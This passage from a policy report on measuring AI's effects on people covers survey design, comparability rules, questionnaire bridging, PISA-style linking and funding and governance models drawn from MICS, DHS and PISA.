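Unlike MICS, a panel survey returns to the same people in each round, so researchers could check whether a teenager's mood worsened after she began using a companion chatbot. Comparing her with her earlier self removes the effect of any lasting difference between her and other teenagers. Other events could still explain the change, because a girl whose parents divorce may become depressed and turn to a chatbot in the same month.

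Panels also measure change more precisely because they follow the same people, just as testers can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same questions. But people drop out. If 15% leave each year, only 61% remain after three years, and those who have had bad experiences may leave first.

Denmark surveys firms on whether they use AI and keeps a monthly register of every wage payment. Bonin and colleagues linked the two and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at other firms. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff and was due to reduced hiring, not layoffs.

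A household survey could do the same for people by asking permission to link their answers to school, health or employment records. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, but researchers could compare the two groups' survey answers to see how. A bigger obstacle is that many countries rely on MICS because their records are incomplete, so linked studies would come mostly from rich countries and their results might not apply elsewhere.

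Google and Fab AI plan to repeat the Sierra Leone trial in other countries using a common protocol. They registered their analysis in advance and paid an outside firm to write the tests, which makes the results more credible. But the company that sells the product also chooses what to test and where.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) shows another way to share a protocol. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, while the researchers decided how to measure learning, mainly through supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The average is informative, but because each class used AI differently, a difference between two universities could come from the design, the students or the instructor.

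Comparing countries would take much larger trials. With a margin of error of 0.23 in each country, as in Sierra Leone, two countries' results would have to differ by about 0.33 before we could be confident that the difference was real. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many classes, or nearly 200 per country.

Trials also have ethical limits. Researchers must not expose children to sexual deepfakes to measure the harm, but they can test protections, for example by giving a new reporting tool to half of a group of schools. Most trials are also short. Parikh and colleagues compare brief experiments with AI to studying someone's diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory.

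**Staggered releases.** Companies often launch a feature in some countries before others. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in products or policy as natural experiments. Suppose a company introduces a night-time limit on its companion chatbot in Kenya in January and in Uganda in July. Between December and June, the share of teenagers who sleep badly falls from 12% to 8% in Kenya and from 11% to 10% in Uganda. The estimated effect of the limit is the difference between the two changes:

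**(8 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −3 percentage points**

The calculation assumes that sleep would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the limit. If Kenya's schools also started their day later that spring, the estimate would be wrong. Using several countries and release dates makes such a coincidence less likely, and a company could largely rule it out by choosing the order of countries at random. The limit can also affect sleep in Uganda, because a teenager there may talk online to Kenyan friends who now go to bed earlier.

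*How Does AI Change Labor Demand* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) already applies a single method to 41 countries to study how demand for workers changes after firms adopt AI. But firms choose when to adopt, and a firm already planning to hire fewer people may adopt AI for that reason. A company's release date for a whole country, by contrast, does not depend on any one user's plans.

Survey teams would need to know the dates in advance to interview people before the change. Long fieldwork could even help, because a product released halfway through would divide the households into those interviewed before and after it. Nepal's teams took five months to visit all their areas. If the office had put those areas in random order, households interviewed before and after a release would be comparable without extra interviews.

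## Which comparability rules would have to change

Interviewing households before and after a product's release is informative only if both groups answer the same question in the same way. The MICS rules make this fairly easy for drinking water or vaccination, but an AI product, its name and its uses can all change between two survey rounds.

### Rules that can stay as they are

Surveys of AI's effects need probability sampling as much as surveys of vaccination do. Hancioglu and Arnold write that quota samples do not give valid estimates for a population. AI agents can also now fill in open online polls, which is a new reason to avoid them, whereas an interviewer who visits a preselected home knows that a person answered.

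Denominators should also stay fixed and include people who are offline. Suppose 36% of a country's internet-using children use AI in both 2026 and 2029, while the share of children online rises from 50% to 80%. A survey of internet users would find no change, even though AI use among all children would have risen from 18% to 29%.

The ban on substitution is also worth keeping, although PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, lets countries draw reserve schools in advance to replace schools that refuse. Dietrich and Klingsbjerg-Besrechel (2026), in *PISA 2025*, report that only 46% of Denmark's eligible sampled schools took part in 2025, down from 88% in 2022. Reserve schools brought the figure to 71%, still below PISA's minimum. An analysis found no significant differences between participating and non-participating schools, but it could compare only recorded characteristics.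 In a survey about AI, families who have had a bad experience with it might be the ones who refuse, and replacing them with willing neighbours would not correct for their absence.

Published questionnaires and open data matter even more for AI, because analysts will often have to regroup old answers. Openness also lets researchers learn more from each interview. Hancioglu and Arnold note that by 2013 researchers had published more than 1,100 articles based mainly on DHS data. The questions in model evaluations are an exception, because they have to stay secret while they are in use.

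Other rules need replacing or extending.

| MICS rule | Revised rule for AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One definition, with local names filled in | Define use by what the person did, and add a dated local list of products | More questions and more testing |
| A large survey every few years | The same survey, with short waves in between | Thousands of extra interviews |
| Base questionnaires plus optional topics | A small fixed core, with one topic in depth each wave | Gaps of years in some topics |
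| No record of a product's version | Record the product and date, then look up the version | Reliance on companies' records |
| Ask only what respondents can know | Ask people about events, and organisations about their AI | A second survey |
| One set of instruments, for people | Separate instruments for people and models, with shared categories | Two teams that must agree on codes |

### Defining AI by what people do with it

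Countries can put local brand names into the MICS question about rehydration salts because the salts are the same under any brand. But a new AI product may do something its predecessor could not, so a question built around the term "AI" and a few product names soon goes out of date.

A question about an action would stay usable for longer. An interviewer could ask, "In the last three months, have you asked a computer or phone program something in your own words and got an answer it wrote for you?" and then read out a few products that are common locally. Similar questions would cover making pictures or videos, talking to a program for company, and having a program carry out a task such as a purchase. Each country would update its product list before every survey wave and publish the dated list with the data.

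The product names are still useful, because abstract wording confused people in Gallup's trials. But names also remind people of products they have used, so a list of twelve would probably produce more yes answers than a list of six. Countries should therefore be free to choose which products they name, but they should all name the same number.

Interviewers should record each action and each product separately. Many people now see an AI-written summary above their search results, and it is debatable whether that counts as using AI. If the summaries have their own answer code, analysts can decide later whether to count them.

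This approach needs four questions where UNICEF used one, and survey teams would have to test all four in every language. Some borderline cases would remain, such as a phone keyboard that suggests the next sentence.

### Shorter periods and more frequent waves

MICS rounds were five years apart until 2007 and three years apart after that, according to Hancioglu and Arnold. A country that measured AI use only in 2022 and 2025 would have one figure from before most people had heard of chatbots, one from after millions had begun using them, and none from the years between.

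A full MICS survey every six months would be far too expensive. A cheaper plan is to keep the large survey and phone some of the same households between rounds with a few questions. Because phone and in-person answers can differ so much, analysts should compare phone waves only with other phone waves. The large survey would show how far the phone results had moved from the in-person ones, and would include people who have no phone.

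Six phone waves of 2,000 people would add 12,000 short interviews over three years. With AI use near 40% and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on a change between two waves would be about 3.7 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a surge like the one in China after DeepSeek's release. In a country where use grows by three points a year, the changes measured between six-monthly waves would be mostly noise, and annual waves would be better value.

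The reference period should depend on the question. Three months suits questions about use and is the period Eurostat uses. Questions about uncommon harms need 12 months, because a three-month period would catch roughly a quarter as many cases. People are more likely to forget or misdate events over the longer period, so interviewers should name the starting month instead of saying "in the past year".

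### A small core and one topic in depth

MICS questionnaires grew partly because dropping a question ends its trend data. A survey on AI would face more pressure to grow, since new products keep raising new concerns.

PISA limits this pressure by rotating its main subject. It tests science, reading and maths every time but concentrates on one of them, which was science in both 2015 and 2025. Countries can also pay for optional additions. According to the OECD's *What is PISA?*, 22 countries and economies took an optional English test in 2025.

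An AI survey could have a core of about ten questions. Four would cover the kinds of use, one the frequency, and the rest outcomes such as money lost to fraud. After the core, each large survey would examine one topic in depth, perhaps learning in one round, work in the next and health after that. Keeping a few places free for unforeseen harms would be sensible. The main drawback is that a country might wait nine years between detailed looks at the same topic.

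The core questions should always come first in the interview. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles (2018-2025)* reports that pupils who took the reading test in the second hour scored, on average, over 10 points lower than those who took it in the first. That gap is roughly half a year of learning or more at this age, since the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts a full year at about 20 points. If a new module pushed the core questions to the end of a long interview, respondents' tiredness could create a false trend.

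Rotating topics among respondents would avoid the long gaps. Dietrich and Klingsbjerg-Besrechel describe how PISA does this: 31% of pupils get science and maths, 31% get science and reading, and only 6% get reading and maths. A household survey with four AI topics could give each person two. With 12,000 respondents, 6,000 would answer on each topic, but only 2,000 would answer on both topics in any pair. Estimates that connect two topics, such as whether heavy users of AI at school also sleep badly, would therefore have much wider margins of error.

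### Recording the system version

MICS has no rule about versions because it has not needed one. But two people who both "used ChatGPT" in the same year may have used very different systems, and neither is likely to know which one they used.

Interviewers should therefore ask only for what people can report: the product, whether they pay for it, and roughly when they last used it. The programme would keep a separate register of which version each company offered in each country on each date. If a girl in Nairobi says she last used a chatbot in early March and doesn't pay for it, analysts can look up which version free users in Kenya had then.

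The match will often be imprecise. Companies test new versions on some of their users, and a product may send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, so for many entries the register could give only a short list of possible versions. The register would also depend on companies' cooperation. Exact dates combined with product names could help someone identify a respondent, so the public data should show only the month.

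Model evaluations need a stricter rule because testers don't have to rely on memory. Testers should record the exact model version, settings, tools, prompts and date, and treat a change in any of them as a change of instrument.

### People who do not know AI affected them

MICS leaves out questions that respondents cannot answer. In a survey about AI, that rule would exclude most questions about ambient exposure, including those about automated decisions on loans, jobs and benefits.

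The alternative is to divide the question between households and lenders. People know whether they applied for a loan, who turned them down and whether anyone explained why, while lenders know whether they use AI. Suppose that 20% of adults applied for a loan last year, and that lenders who received 60% of the applications used AI to assess them. If each applicant applied only once, AI was used to assess about 12% of adults. Asking respondents which lender they used would improve the estimate, because poorer applicants may go to different lenders.

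This requires a second survey, of organisations, and probably a law to make them answer. The result is only an estimate of exposure and cannot show that the AI treated anybody unfairly. The programme should publish it separately from the exposure that people report themselves, because adding the two would count some people twice.

Some effects, such as a fake sexual image that its victim never sees, would escape both surveys.

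### Separate instruments for people and models

A national index of AI risk that combined survey results with test scores would have no meaningful denominator, because the survey results describe people and the test scores describe answers to test questions. Governments will still be tempted to create one.

It would be better to keep the two instruments separate but have them share one list of AI uses, such as health advice, schoolwork and companionship, and one list of harms, such as money lost, unfair decisions and sexual image abuse. The OECD's framework for incident reports could adopt the same harm categories.

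Suppose a survey finds that 30% of a country's mothers have asked a chatbot about a child's illness, mostly in Telugu. Testers would then know to ask the same products about children's illnesses in Telugu. If 10% of the answers are unsafe, the two figures together show a problem that deserves attention. Multiplying them to get 3% would be wrong, because some mothers ask many questions and others ignore the advice.

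Even with shared categories, one team might code a conversation about exam stress as schoolwork and another might code it as emotional support, so both teams would need to code a sample of the same cases and compare their results.

### Bridging an old question and a new one

Some questions will have to change, however careful the design. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026), a handbook chapter on test scores, distinguishes equating, which maintains a testing programme's own scale, from linking, which relates its scores to other scales. When a survey changes its definition of AI use, the old and new results can usually be linked but not equated, because the questions measure slightly different things.

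To link results from the old and new questionnaires, the programme randomly assigns half the households in every cluster to each one. The same interviewers visit both halves in the same weeks, so any difference in results comes from the questionnaire or from chance.

In an invented example, 38% of people report using AI when asked the old question, and 46% do when asked the new one in the same month. In a later wave, interviewers ask only the new question, and 60% report using AI. Analysts would then need to estimate the figure for the old question.

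| Method | Assumption | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | The old figure is always the same fraction of the new one | 60 × 38 / 46 | 49.6% |
| Odds | The old odds are always the same fraction of the new odds | See below | 51.9% |
| Difference | The new question always adds the same number of points | 60 − (46 − 38) | 52.0% |

The odds of a yes answer are the share who say yes divided by the share who do not. In the bridge, the odds were 38/62, or 0.613, for the old question and 46/54, or 0.852, for the new one, so the old odds were 0.72 times the new. A result of 60% on the new question means odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 0.72 gives odds of about 1.08, or 51.9% on the old question.

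Measured by the old question, AI use has risen by 11.6, 13.9 or 14 points, depending on which of the three methods is used. All three start from the same data, and the bridge itself gives no way to tell which estimate is right.

The odds method is the safest default because it gives plausible results at the extremes. If the new question found that everyone used AI, the ratio method would put the old figure at 83%, even though there would be no non-users. If the new figure fell to 5%, the difference method would give minus 3%. But all three methods could be wrong. If the extra yes answers come from people who use one new product, and that product triples its share of users, the old question would miss far more people than any of the methods predicts. A second bridge in the later wave would measure how many people the old question misses by then, which is a good reason to keep that question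 for part of the sample for several years.

Bridges also have sampling error. With 1,000 people in each half, the gap of eight points has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, even if clustering affects both halves equally and cancels out. Reducing that to two points would take about 4,650 people in each half, roughly the size of a whole survey. Asking everyone both questions would be much more precise, but answering the first may remind people of uses they then report in the second.

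The programme should also estimate the link between answers to the old and new wording separately for each major group, because new wording can affect groups very differently. When the US Census Bureau changed its question to firms, the effect differed greatly between industries.

### When a bridge misled the statisticians

The official US unemployment rate comes from a monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey. Before introducing a new questionnaire in January 1994, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau tested it for 18 months on a separate sample of about 12,000 households, while the main survey continued with the old one.

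The first comparison suggested the new questionnaire would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. After the changeover, the agencies gave the old questionnaire to the separate sample for a few months, and that sample still showed higher unemployment than the main survey. Most of the gap had therefore come from the separate sample and how interviewers surveyed it. The economists Anne Polivka and Stephen Miller later concluded that the new questionnaire had little effect on the overall rate.

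Without the swap, analysts might have adjusted decades of unemployment figures for an effect that barely existed. Splitting each cluster at random avoids this problem. PISA did something similar when its science test became adaptive in 2025, with later questions depending on a pupil's earlier answers. A quarter of the pupils who took science got a version with a fixed sequence of questions.

### How price indices replace products that vanish

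Statisticians who measure inflation deal with disappearing products every month. Suppose a phone costs €200 in January and €210 in February, and then shops stop selling it. Statisticians choose a replacement and find its February price, say €300. If the replacement costs €294 in March, they compare that with its own February price, not with the old phone's €210, and record a 2% fall. The index goes from 100 in January to 105 in February and 102.9 in March.

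This is called the overlap method. It treats the €90 gap in February as a difference in quality, which is reasonable if both phones were selling normally but less so if the shops were clearing out the old one.

A survey can treat its product list in the same way. When a country replaces a chatbot that is losing users with a popular new one, interviewers would ask about both for one wave. Analysts could then calculate AI use under each list from the same interviews and link the two series.

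Price indices link by ratio, which works because prices have no upper limit. A percentage of people cannot exceed 100, so the odds method is usually better for surveys. Errors also accumulate over a long chain of links. If each link has an independent error of two points, five in a row have a combined error of about 4.5. The wording of the question about actions stays fixed, so analysts can use it to compare distant waves directly instead of linking across every change of list.

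### Secret anchor questions

Tests with many questions can also be linked by anchors, which are questions that appear in both the old test and the new one. PISA keeps most of its repeated questions confidential so that schools cannot teach them.

PISA connects its tests using item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer like this:

**chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

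Here *θ* (theta) is the ability of the person or system taking the test, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak performers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

Suppose the anchor questions in a chatbot test have a difficulty of 1, with *a* set to 1, and a new system gets 73% of them right. The formula puts its ability at 2. If the same system gets half of a batch of new questions right, their difficulty must also be 2. The new questions are now on the old scale and can serve as anchors next time. In practice, analysts estimate all the values together from many test-takers' answers. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report Ch 11 Scaling PISA Data* explains that the 2022 analysis kept the previous round's values for repeated questions and estimated values only for the new ones.

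Anchors can fail in a single language. In *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*, the OECD reports that in 115 of 125 country-and-language groups, more than 85% of the maths questions worked well enough to keep their international values. But in Viet Nam, 34 of the 87 reading questions needed their own values, so the OECD could not firmly link the country's reading results to the international scale. Testers of multilingual chatbots would need to run the same check on every language.

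PISA requires at least 250 responses before it gives a question separate values for one group, a threshold that would be hard to reach with chatbots. Desai and colleagues' large comparison of benchmarks covered just 53 models, and asking one model the same question 250 times would not help much, because it remains one test-taker. The formula also assumes that a single ability lies behind all the answers. That may be roughly true of maths, but safety benchmarks agree only weakly with one another, which suggests it is not true of "safety".

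Secrecy is also harder to maintain, because testers usually have to send their questions to a company's computers. Contracts could forbid the company from keeping the questions, and testers could look for leaks by comparing results on the anchors with results on new questions of similar difficulty. A model that should get 70% of the anchors right but gets 85% has probably seen some of them. Testers should then retire those questions and publish them, so that outsiders can at least judge the quality of past tests.

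### How PISA reports linking error

No link is exact, and PISA publishes an estimate of how inexact its links are. The OECD analyses the earlier test twice, once with the original estimates of the questions' difficulty and once with estimates that include the newer data. Each country gets a slightly different average the second time. In its simple form, the linking error is:

**linking error = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_G²) / G]**

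Each *d* is the change in one country's average, and *G* is the number of countries. If four countries' averages change by +3, −1, −4 and +2 points, the linking error is √(30/4), or about 2.7 points. The OECD uses a version that limits the influence of unusual countries.

Anyone who compares two years then adds this error to the two sampling errors:

**standard error of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + linking error²)**

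The published linking error for reading between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points. If a country had a standard error of 2.5 points in each year, the margin of error on the change would be 6.9 points without the linking error and 10.4 points with it. A fall of nine points would therefore look like a clear decline only if the linking error were ignored. Testing more pupils would reduce the sampling errors but not the linking error.

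This figure shows how much the averages move when analysts re-estimate the model. It leaves out how much a trend depends on which questions happen to be repeated, which PISA's linking error measured before 2015. An AI programme with only a few anchor questions should report both.

When methods change, UNICEF recalculates old figures if it can, while the OECD leaves PISA's past results alone and widens the margin of error on the trend by adding a linking error. A programme measuring AI's effects could recalculate old figures where the original answers are detailed enough and publish a linking error where they are not. If neither is possible, it should declare a break in the series.

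### A specimen indicator for fraud

Scams were the most common AI worry among children and parents in UNICEF's survey. They also show why it is hard to write an indicator for AI. A man who sends money after a call from someone who sounds like his daughter may find out that the voice was fake, but he is unlikely to know how the caller produced it.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Percentage of adults who lost money to fraud that used a fake voice, photo or video |
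| Numerator | Adults who answer yes to both questions |
| Denominator | All adults interviewed, including those who are offline or answer "don't know" |
| Reference period | The 12 months before the interview, with the starting month named |
| Question 1 | "Since [month] last year, have you lost money because someone tricked you?" |
| Question 2, if yes | "Did they use a voice, photo or video that seemed to show a real person but turned out to be fake?" |
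| Countries may change | Words for local kinds of payment, such as mobile money, and the translation after testing |
| Countries may not change | The period, the order of the questions or the people who count in the denominator |
| Break in the series | Any change to question 2, the period or the way of interviewing. A change to question 1, unless a bridge measures its effect to within 15% of the figure |

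Question 2 leaves out the term "AI" because the term would turn a question about what happened into a question about technology. The indicator will therefore include some fakes made with older software and miss scam emails written by a chatbot. Question 1 is a useful check because it counts all losses to fraud, whatever the method. If AI makes fraud more common without leaving visible signs, only question 1 will show the increase. Interviewers could also ask how much money the person lost and how they discovered the fake. The answer about discovery would separate cases confirmed by a bank or the police from suspicions.

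Asking in two steps reduces mistaken answers. Suppose 1% of adults have lost money to a fake voice or video, and 70% of them report it. If interviewers asked everyone a single question and 1% of the other adults said yes by mistake, the survey would find 1.7%. With two steps, only people who have lost money hear question 2. If 7% of adults had lost money to ordinary fraud and one in 20 of them wrongly reported a fake, the survey would find 0.7% plus 0.35%, or about 1.05%. This is close to the true 1%, though a third of the yes answers would still be mistaken.

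The rule on breaks is strict because bridges work badly for rare events, so questions about rarer harms generally have to keep the same wording for longer. If 8% of adults have lost money to any kind of fraud, a bridge with 5,000 adults in each half could measure the effect of rewording question 1 to within about 1.1 points, which is 13% of the figure and just inside the limit. For the 1% who lost money to a fake voice or video, the margin would be 0.4 points, or 40% of the figure.

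### Who has to be told about a break

Bad fieldwork can also break comparability. *PISA tests* (2026), a Catalan News report, describes how Catalonia exempted 23.2% of pupils from the 2025 test, when PISA's limit is 5%. Catalonia's results still appeared, showing improvement in all three subjects and scores above the Spanish and OECD averages. They are not comparable with results from other places or earlier years, and the improvement may simply reflect which pupils were missing.

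The OECD's *Reader's guide* explains that a group of technical advisers and a sampling referee reviews the quality of each country's data and recommends how to treat any problems. An AI programme should write down its limits for non-response and exclusions before fieldwork, so that nobody can adjust them to protect a welcome result. After a break in comparability, it should print the old and new series separately, with no line joining them, and leave any percentage change between them out of its press releases.

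### Are trends meaningful when the products keep changing?

A sceptic could accept all these rules and still doubt that the results would mean much. Someone who "used AI" in 2023 probably typed a question and read the answer, while in 2026 the same person might give an AI agent a day's work. A bridge between survey rounds would not detect this change, so the share of users could stay at 60% while AI's effect on their lives grew greatly.

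This is a good objection to relying on trends in use. It has less force against trends in outcomes, because losing a month's wages to a fraudster means much the same whichever product the fraudster used. Similarly, PISA could measure pupils' maths skills in 2015 without defining a chatbot. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries were using AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD could still compare maths scores with those from ten years earlier, and found that the average had fallen by 22 points. This does not show that chatbots caused the fall, some of which came before they were widely available, but researchers studying the cause have a consistent series to work with.

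Outcome measures also need safeguards. The OECD checked whether tired or careless pupils could explain the decline in reading. It found that the share of pupils who gave the same answer to contradictory statements was somewhat lower in 2025 than in 2018, which is evidence against carelessness, but pupils also reported making less effort.

AI can change what an outcome measures. A grade for an essay written at home used to reflect mainly the pupil's own ability, but now it may also reflect a chatbot's. The programme should therefore use grades from supervised exams. Fraud losses need adjusting for inflation, and the median loss and the share of people affected are safer measures than the average, which a few huge losses can dominate.

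## Who would run it, pay for it and have access

Rules about breaks and exclusions only help if the organisation publishing the figures will apply them to a result it dislikes. MICS tries to ensure this by dividing the work. UNICEF writes the questionnaires, recommends the sampling method and reviews the results, while a national agency interviews the households and owns the data.

Serbia's latest survey followed this arrangement. According to UNICEF's *Information on the Seventh Round of the Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey (MICS7)* (2025), the national statistical office planned to send out 11 teams, about 70 people in all, between September and December 2025. UNICEF, the UN Population Fund, the Serbian state and other partners paid for it. The Statistical Institute of Belize says the duties of those overseeing that country's survey include reviewing the final report, giving guidance on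 ethics and seeking funds.

### Whom the MICS model protects against

This arrangement would protect an AI survey well from interference by AI companies. A company could not choose the questions or respondents, or withhold an embarrassing result. UNICEF's review would also make it harder for a ministry to improve a figure by quietly changing the method.

The protection is much weaker if the government does not want the answer. A government may use AI to look for benefit fraud, buy face recognition for its police or subsidise a national AI company. The same government would decide whether its statistical office asks about wrongly stopped benefits, and when to publish the results. Some people might also be reluctant to criticise a ministry's AI system to an interviewer who works for the state.

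This has happened with less sensitive subjects. *In the wake of USAID cuts* (Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers could not get DHS data or findings for some countries, sometimes because of the political implications.

Each country could partly address this by committing, before fieldwork, to a publication date and to depositing the anonymised answers in an archive abroad. A university or polling company could ask the questions about the government's own AI, just as Ipsos helped to ask the questions for Disrupting Harm. But a statistical office has the census frame and the legal authority to use it, and ministers are probably more likely to act on figures their own country produced.

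### What the surveys have cost

The first round of MICS surveys was cheap, averaging about $80,000 per survey according to Khan and Hancioglu. China's was the most expensive at more than $500,000, but it covered 60,027 households, so it cost only about $8 per household.

| Survey | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| First round, mid-1990s | $80,000 on average |
| Third round, mid-2000s | $300,000 on average, or $356,000 with headquarters costs |
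| Fourth round, 2010–2012 | $746,000 on average |
| Belize, seventh round | $950,000 |
| Zimbabwe, next survey | $2.3 million |
| South Sudan, seventh round | More than $4 million |

The figures for the third and fourth rounds come from *UNICEF Evaluation of the Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS)* (Plowman, 2014). The budgets of the 42 fourth-round surveys it examined ranged from $127,300 in St Lucia to $2 million in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with a median of $534,000.

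The rise between those two rounds looks larger than it was because the $300,000 is what UNICEF spent per country, while the $746,000 also includes money from other donors. UNICEF paid about 75% of the later figure, or $560,000. Samples had also grown by an estimated 29%.

Both averages leave out most of what governments contribute, such as staff time and vehicles. Only 19 of the 42 budgets included any value for these contributions, and not all of them covered the same items. The fourth-round figure also excludes technical help from UNICEF's regional offices, estimated at $33,000 to $50,000 per country.

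The Statistical Institute of Belize valued its survey of just over 5,000 households at 1.9 million Belize dollars (about US$950,000), or nearly US$190 per household. South Sudan's figure comes from a local news report, Eye Radio's *NBS, UNICEF launch Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys*.

A funding shortfall can delay a survey. *Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey (MICS)*, a UNICEF fundraising appeal for Zimbabwe, reported that the agency had secured $1.39 million of the $2.3 million it needed, or about 60%. Essential training and fieldwork could not begin until it had 85%.

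Disrupting Harm cost $15 million, according to Safe Online's *Evidence-based actions to end online child sexual exploitation and abuse*. That is about $1.2 million per country if it covers only the first 13 countries, or $600,000 if it covers all 25. The money also paid for work besides the household surveys, such as interviews with police and social workers.

### A rough budget for 30 countries

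A programme to measure AI's effects in 30 countries might cost between $8 million and $37 million a year. The lower figure is for adding AI questions to surveys that countries already run, and the upper figure is for a separate survey in each country. Both are based on a three-year cycle with six waves of phone interviews, each with 2,000 people per country.

| Cost over three years | AI questions added to existing surveys | Separate surveys |
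|---|---|---|
| Household survey, per country | $200,000 | $2.3 million |
| Phone waves, per country | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| Subtotal for 30 countries | $9.6 million | $78 million |
| Central team | $12 million | $24 million |
| Model tests and version register | $3 million | $9 million |
| **Total** | **$24.6 million** | **$111 million** |

The $2.3 million is Zimbabwe's budget. The central team's cost is loosely based on UNICEF's data section. That section had about $10 million a year in 2012 and 2013, and roughly $4 million of that went to countries as survey grants. The other figures, including the price of $10 to $25 per phone interview, are guesses.

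The total depends most on the price of the household survey, since every extra $100,000 per country adds $3 million. If surveys in many of the 30 countries cost as much as South Sudan's, even the upper figure would be too low.

Adding questions to MICS is cheap, but it would limit what the programme could measure. MICS gives its individual adult questionnaires only to people aged 15 to 49, so it could not measure fraud against pensioners. Most rich countries do not take part in MICS and would have to add the questions to their own national surveys.

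Publishing only national figures would save money with less damage. Development Initiatives' *What are household surveys?* explains that a survey's size depends on how many regions need their own results, not on the country's population. Uganda's four DHS surveys after 2010 ranged from 4,500 to 20,000 households. An AI programme could start with national figures and let countries pay for regional ones.

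Even the upper estimate is less than the roughly $47 million a year that the United States had agreed to spend on the DHS.

### How the Demographic and Health Surveys lost their funder

The US government ended the DHS programme on 24 February 2025, according to *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys*, a report by PRB, an American population research organisation. The cancelled contract was worth about $237 million and was due to run from 2024 to 2029. Abdel Ghany (2026) writes in *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee that the cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys in progress in 25 countries.

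For several months the website stayed online, but researchers could not request data for new projects. Some began sharing datasets without permission because they feared the archive would disappear.

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave $39 million, which has to last until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money keeps the archive open and pays for surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. It does not pay for most of the training, technical support and research on methods that the programme used to provide. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way.

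The poorest countries had the most to lose because they relied most on the DHS. It supplied 57% of the data on deaths of children under five for the least developed countries in the UN's 2024 population estimates, compared with 16% for all countries.

Abdel Ghany and colleagues report that between 2018 and 2024, other donors and governments added $1.46 for every dollar that the US aid agency, USAID, put into a survey, so USAID paid about 41% of the cost of individual surveys. But it also paid for what all the surveys shared, including the standards, the quality checks and the archive. PRB notes that countries that had never relied on USAID carried on without interruption, though they too presumably used the shared tools.

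An AI programme with 30 national funders could therefore still fail if a single donor paid for its central team. Having several donors whose grants end in different years would be safer, with none providing more than about a quarter of the central budget. The DHS has not managed this, as Gates provides about 90% of the emergency money. A foundation official told the Population Association of America's annual meeting in May 2026 that the rescue effort had had limited success in attracting other donors. MICS is also exposed because UNICEF pays for so much of each survey.

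AI companies could easily pay for the whole programme, but it would then depend on the companies whose products it was studying. Any money they contribute should come through a levy or a pooled fund that gives them no say over the questions or the publication date.

Countries own their DHS data, but the American contractor ICF controls access to it. In May 2026 ICF began looking for partners to host backup copies, and Abdel Ghany doubts whether ICF has the legal right to arrange this. An AI programme's first agreement with each country should specify who may copy the data and who takes over the archive if the programme closes.

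### Which organisation could host the programme

No existing organisation has the authority to do all the work of measuring AI's effects across countries. The bodies below can set standards or attach conditions to their help, but none can force a country to run a household survey on AI or companies everywhere to open their records.

| Body | What it does now | Its main source of influence |
|---|---|---|
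| UN Statistical Commission | Agrees standards for official statistics | National statistical offices helped to write the standards |
| UNICEF | Supports MICS and part-runs Disrupting Harm | Conditions on the surveys it funds |
| OECD | Runs PISA and a framework for AI incident reports | Countries that join PISA must meet its technical standards |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarises existing research every year | The reputation of its 40 experts |
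| UN Global Dialogue on AI | Brings governments together for up to two days a year | Publicity and political agreement |
| Network of AI institutes | Runs joint model tests | Technical skill and members' access to models |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal | Would depend on what governments sign |

The UN Statistical Commission is the natural body to approve the definitions, because countries' chief statisticians meet there every year. Its task force on the future of demographic and health surveys is due to report in March 2027. According to PRB, John Wilmoth, the head of the UN Population Division, described a tension between countries' ownership of surveys and the need to standardise them. He thinks an agreed list of indicators can ease this tension, as with the Sustainable Development Goals. A few AI indicators could go on the same list.

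**UNICEF** has the most relevant experience and is already adapting its tools for this kind of work. Zimbabwe's next MICS is to include a module on gender-based violence that involves technology. The appeal for that survey describes MICS Plus, a scheme for tracking key indicators over six months, which is close to what the phone waves would need. But UNICEF's mandate centres on children, and it campaigns on the subject it measures. UN News' *Children are turning to AI for homework* reported its call for stronger protections and repeated both of the mistaken statistics from UNICEF's publicity. UNICEF would need to keep its statisticians separate from its campaigners.

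The **OECD** has already solved many of the technical problems through PISA, a test that countries outside the organisation can also join. However, its members are mostly rich, and its AI principles are recommendations that governments can ignore without penalty. Countries that had no part in writing the rules may not want to adopt them.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the UN's AI panel the job of analysing existing research, but no power to demand data and no budget for fieldwork. Staff support has to come from existing UN resources, and the resolution invites voluntary contributions. So the panel could not run the survey itself, though it could use the results.

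Governments also disagreed about independence when they negotiated the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both wanted the panel protected from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The article also describes UN agencies fighting over mandates as donor money shrinks, which is a risk for any programme that several of them would share.

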